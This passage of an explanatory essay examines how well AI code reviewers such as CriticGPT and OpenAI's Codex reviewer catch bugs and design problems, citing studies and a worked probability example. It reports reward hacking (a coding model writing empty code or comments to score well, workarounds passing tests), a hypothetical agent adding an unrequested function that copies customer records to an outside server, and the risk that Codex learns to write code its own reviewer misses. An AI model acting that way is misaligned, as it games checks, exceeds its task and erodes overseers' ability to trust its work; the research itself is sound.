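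Two other experiments suggest that people don't respond passively. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They gave the labelled code the same scrutiny but spent more time on it. In an older experiment by Spadini and colleagues, summarised by Tufano and colleagues, some of the 85 participants saw existing review comments before they began. The comments helped them find specific types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. An early comment can therefore prompt people to look for more problems of the same kind, and a good design comment might do this too.

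### What CriticGPT added

People also miss a lot on their own, which is the main argument for AI critics. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to critique code so that it could help the contractors whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In this kind of training, people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the original model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

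The researchers needed code with known faults, so they had contractors create it:

1. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in code review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranked several critiques of the altered code.
4. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that it scored highly.

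CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors, although they had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's 63% of the time. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT did.

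CriticGPT's reviews helped the contractors, while GPT-4's didn't help developers find more planted problems, even though people behaved similarly in both experiments. The contractors mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, and their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's alone. The contractors benefited because CriticGPT was better at finding bugs than they were. GPT-4 found slightly fewer of the planted problems than the developers did, so starting from its review gave them little advantage. A maintainer reviewing design in a familiar project is probably more like those developers than like a contractor reading an unfamiliar snippet.

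CriticGPT had limits even with bugs. Its critiques didn't significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. The code samples were short, and there was no repository to search. Contractors inserted bugs into code to train CriticGPT, and one version learned to omit many types of error that were rare among those bugs. The contractors didn't insert awkward interfaces or unnecessary features, so this training did little to reward CriticGPT for mentioning either.

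### A clean review from a cautious reviewer

OpenAI's deployed Codex reviewer is a much more capable descendant of CriticGPT. Trębacz and colleagues found that giving a GPT-5 reviewer access to the repository and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. By October 2025, the Codex reviewer was reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

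The people who built the AI reviewer favour precision over recall so that developers don't abandon it as too noisy. When they train the model that writes code, they favour recall instead. An automatic check can be oversensitive during training because no developer has to read its false alarms.

The reviewer catches real problems. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud version had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

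But favouring precision makes it harder to know what a clean review means. Suppose that 10% of changes contain a serious bug and, independently, 10% contain a serious design problem. An AI reviewer catches 60% of the bugs and 15% of the design problems, and never raises a false alarm. After a clean review, the chances that a problem remains are:

- Bug: (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 4.3%
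- Design problem: (0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%

With these invented but not unreasonable numbers, the clean review more than halves the chance of a bug but barely changes the chance of a design problem. A person who takes the review as approval of the whole change will therefore be far too optimistic about its design. In the talk, Trębacz said people were already starting to rely on the AI reviewer as verification, though the problem wasn't yet prominent by OpenAI's indirect measure, the number of issues that still get through.

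### Claims that a program can check

Bugs suit AI reviewers partly because developers can test whether a reported bug is real. If the reviewer reports that `process` crashes for a customer with no unpaid invoices, a developer can run the function on such a customer and check in seconds. If it reports that `flag` will confuse people, the best test is to wait several months and see how many developers use it incorrectly. Even then, nobody knows whether they would have made fewer mistakes with two separate functions.

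Some bug reports also take work to verify. Trębacz described spending an hour on a Codex comment that looked wrong before discovering that it was right. Experienced engineers hired by OpenAI to evaluate review comments found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Judging design comments depends even more on knowing the project.

This affects training because developers can only reward what they can score. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critic models trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because the ratings were less consistent. Researchers could also plant some design problems, for instance by duplicating an existing function or replacing an accurate name with a misleading one. An unnecessary feature would be much harder to plant, because whether a feature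 is necessary depends on what people want.

Training models to write code raises a similar problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that tests cover only "a thin layer of intent". A repair that fixes the cause of a bug and a workaround that hides the symptom can both pass the tests, and both then earn the same pass-or-fail reward. Language-model judges can assess more of what the user wanted, but a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. Expert reviewers are harder to fool, but there aren't enough of them.

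*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, describes a system in which "optimizing for code quality alone leads to reward hacking." The model wrote empty code or comments because these scored well. The review found no well-documented study that trained a coding model on a learned measure of maintainability and then checked the result with independent measures.

One newer approach adds a judgment about quality to the tests. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026), an agent inspects the solutions that pass the tests, runs further checks and ranks them. Training then gives less weight to those ranked lower. This can reward a proper repair over a workaround, but the agent still has to judge the design long before anyone has tried to maintain the code.

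AI safety research has the same difficulty because nobody can quickly check whether a proposal is worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two research proposals was better. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

### Three ways to divide the work

A team could have people review design first, then use AI to look for defects. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have written their own, so the AI doesn't influence where they look. They didn't test that order, and the WirelessCar developers generally preferred to see the AI review first. CriticGPT's results support leaving more of the bug-finding to AI, but they don't show that people would use the time saved to think about design.

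People who stop looking for bugs may also understand the code less well. Bacchelli and Bird attributed the shortage of deep review comments at Microsoft to reviewers not understanding the change, and checking code for mistakes is one way to understand it. If there is too much code to read, people can't review the design of everything either. A team could reserve human design review for changes that add a feature, a public interface or a dependency between modules, where mistakes are hardest to reverse.

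There is better evidence for written project rules, which greatly improved Codex's results in OpenAI's test, though on problems chosen to fit the rules. Rules help because they turn a judgment into something easier to check. An AI reviewer can't easily establish that the shop would be better off without a second reminder, but it can search for code that breaks a rule against second reminders.

Someone still has to anticipate the design problem, and coding agents often broke design constraints even when Yu and colleagues stated them explicitly. People would also have to keep reviewing the rules in instruction files, since AI reviewers missed nearly all the concerns that humans raised about those files.

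An AI reviewer could also ask a person questions. For the reminder function, it might write, "This adds a second place that emails customers about invoices. Is that intended?" The tool doesn't need to know the shop's plans to ask this, and someone who does know them can answer in one line. But the question has to reach a person, because if the coding agent that wrote the function replies "yes", nobody has considered whether the shop wants a second place that sends these emails.

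This idea has the least evidence, because AI reviewers rarely ask questions and the WirelessCar tool let developers question the AI rather than the reverse. Xu and Wu got coding agents to report conflicts between instructions and code, but didn't measure whether the reports improved people's decisions. A useful trial would plant design problems in real projects and compare people working alone, people who see an AI review first, and people who get a few questions from the AI.

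### Maintenance costs and safety harm

The design problems described so far mostly waste time and money. None of the studies discussed here traces an accident, a security breach or a loss of control over an AI system to a design concern that an AI reviewer missed.

Trębacz warns that the harm could become more serious: people might accept so much AI-written code that they stop understanding their own systems, and subtle failures would then go undetected. This effect hasn't been measured. OpenAI has seen fewer merged pull requests that later need bug fixes, which is mildly reassuring, but Trębacz and colleagues give no figures, and a fall in bug fixes wouldn't show whether people still understand the code.

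In an August 2026 report on automated alignment research, Anthropic cites a similar argument by Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets its errors pass. Design review would carry the same risk wherever a system's safety depended on a judgment that nobody could check quickly.

The design concern closest to safety is probably whether a change should exist at all. Suppose a coding agent adds a function that copies a shop's customer records to an outside server. The function might have a clear name, a tidy interface and no bugs, but a reviewer should still object that nobody asked for it. Meta's drift score is meant to catch unrequested work like this, but a reviewer that looks only for defects could approve it.

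OpenAI's Codex might also learn to write code that its own reviewer doesn't flag, because the same underlying model does both jobs. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems in Codex's code and in human code, and report that it remains similarly effective on both. When they gave the reviewer less computation, however, its ability to find known issues fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. That test included only issues that people had identified, so it couldn't reveal kinds of problems that both people and the AI reviewer had missed.
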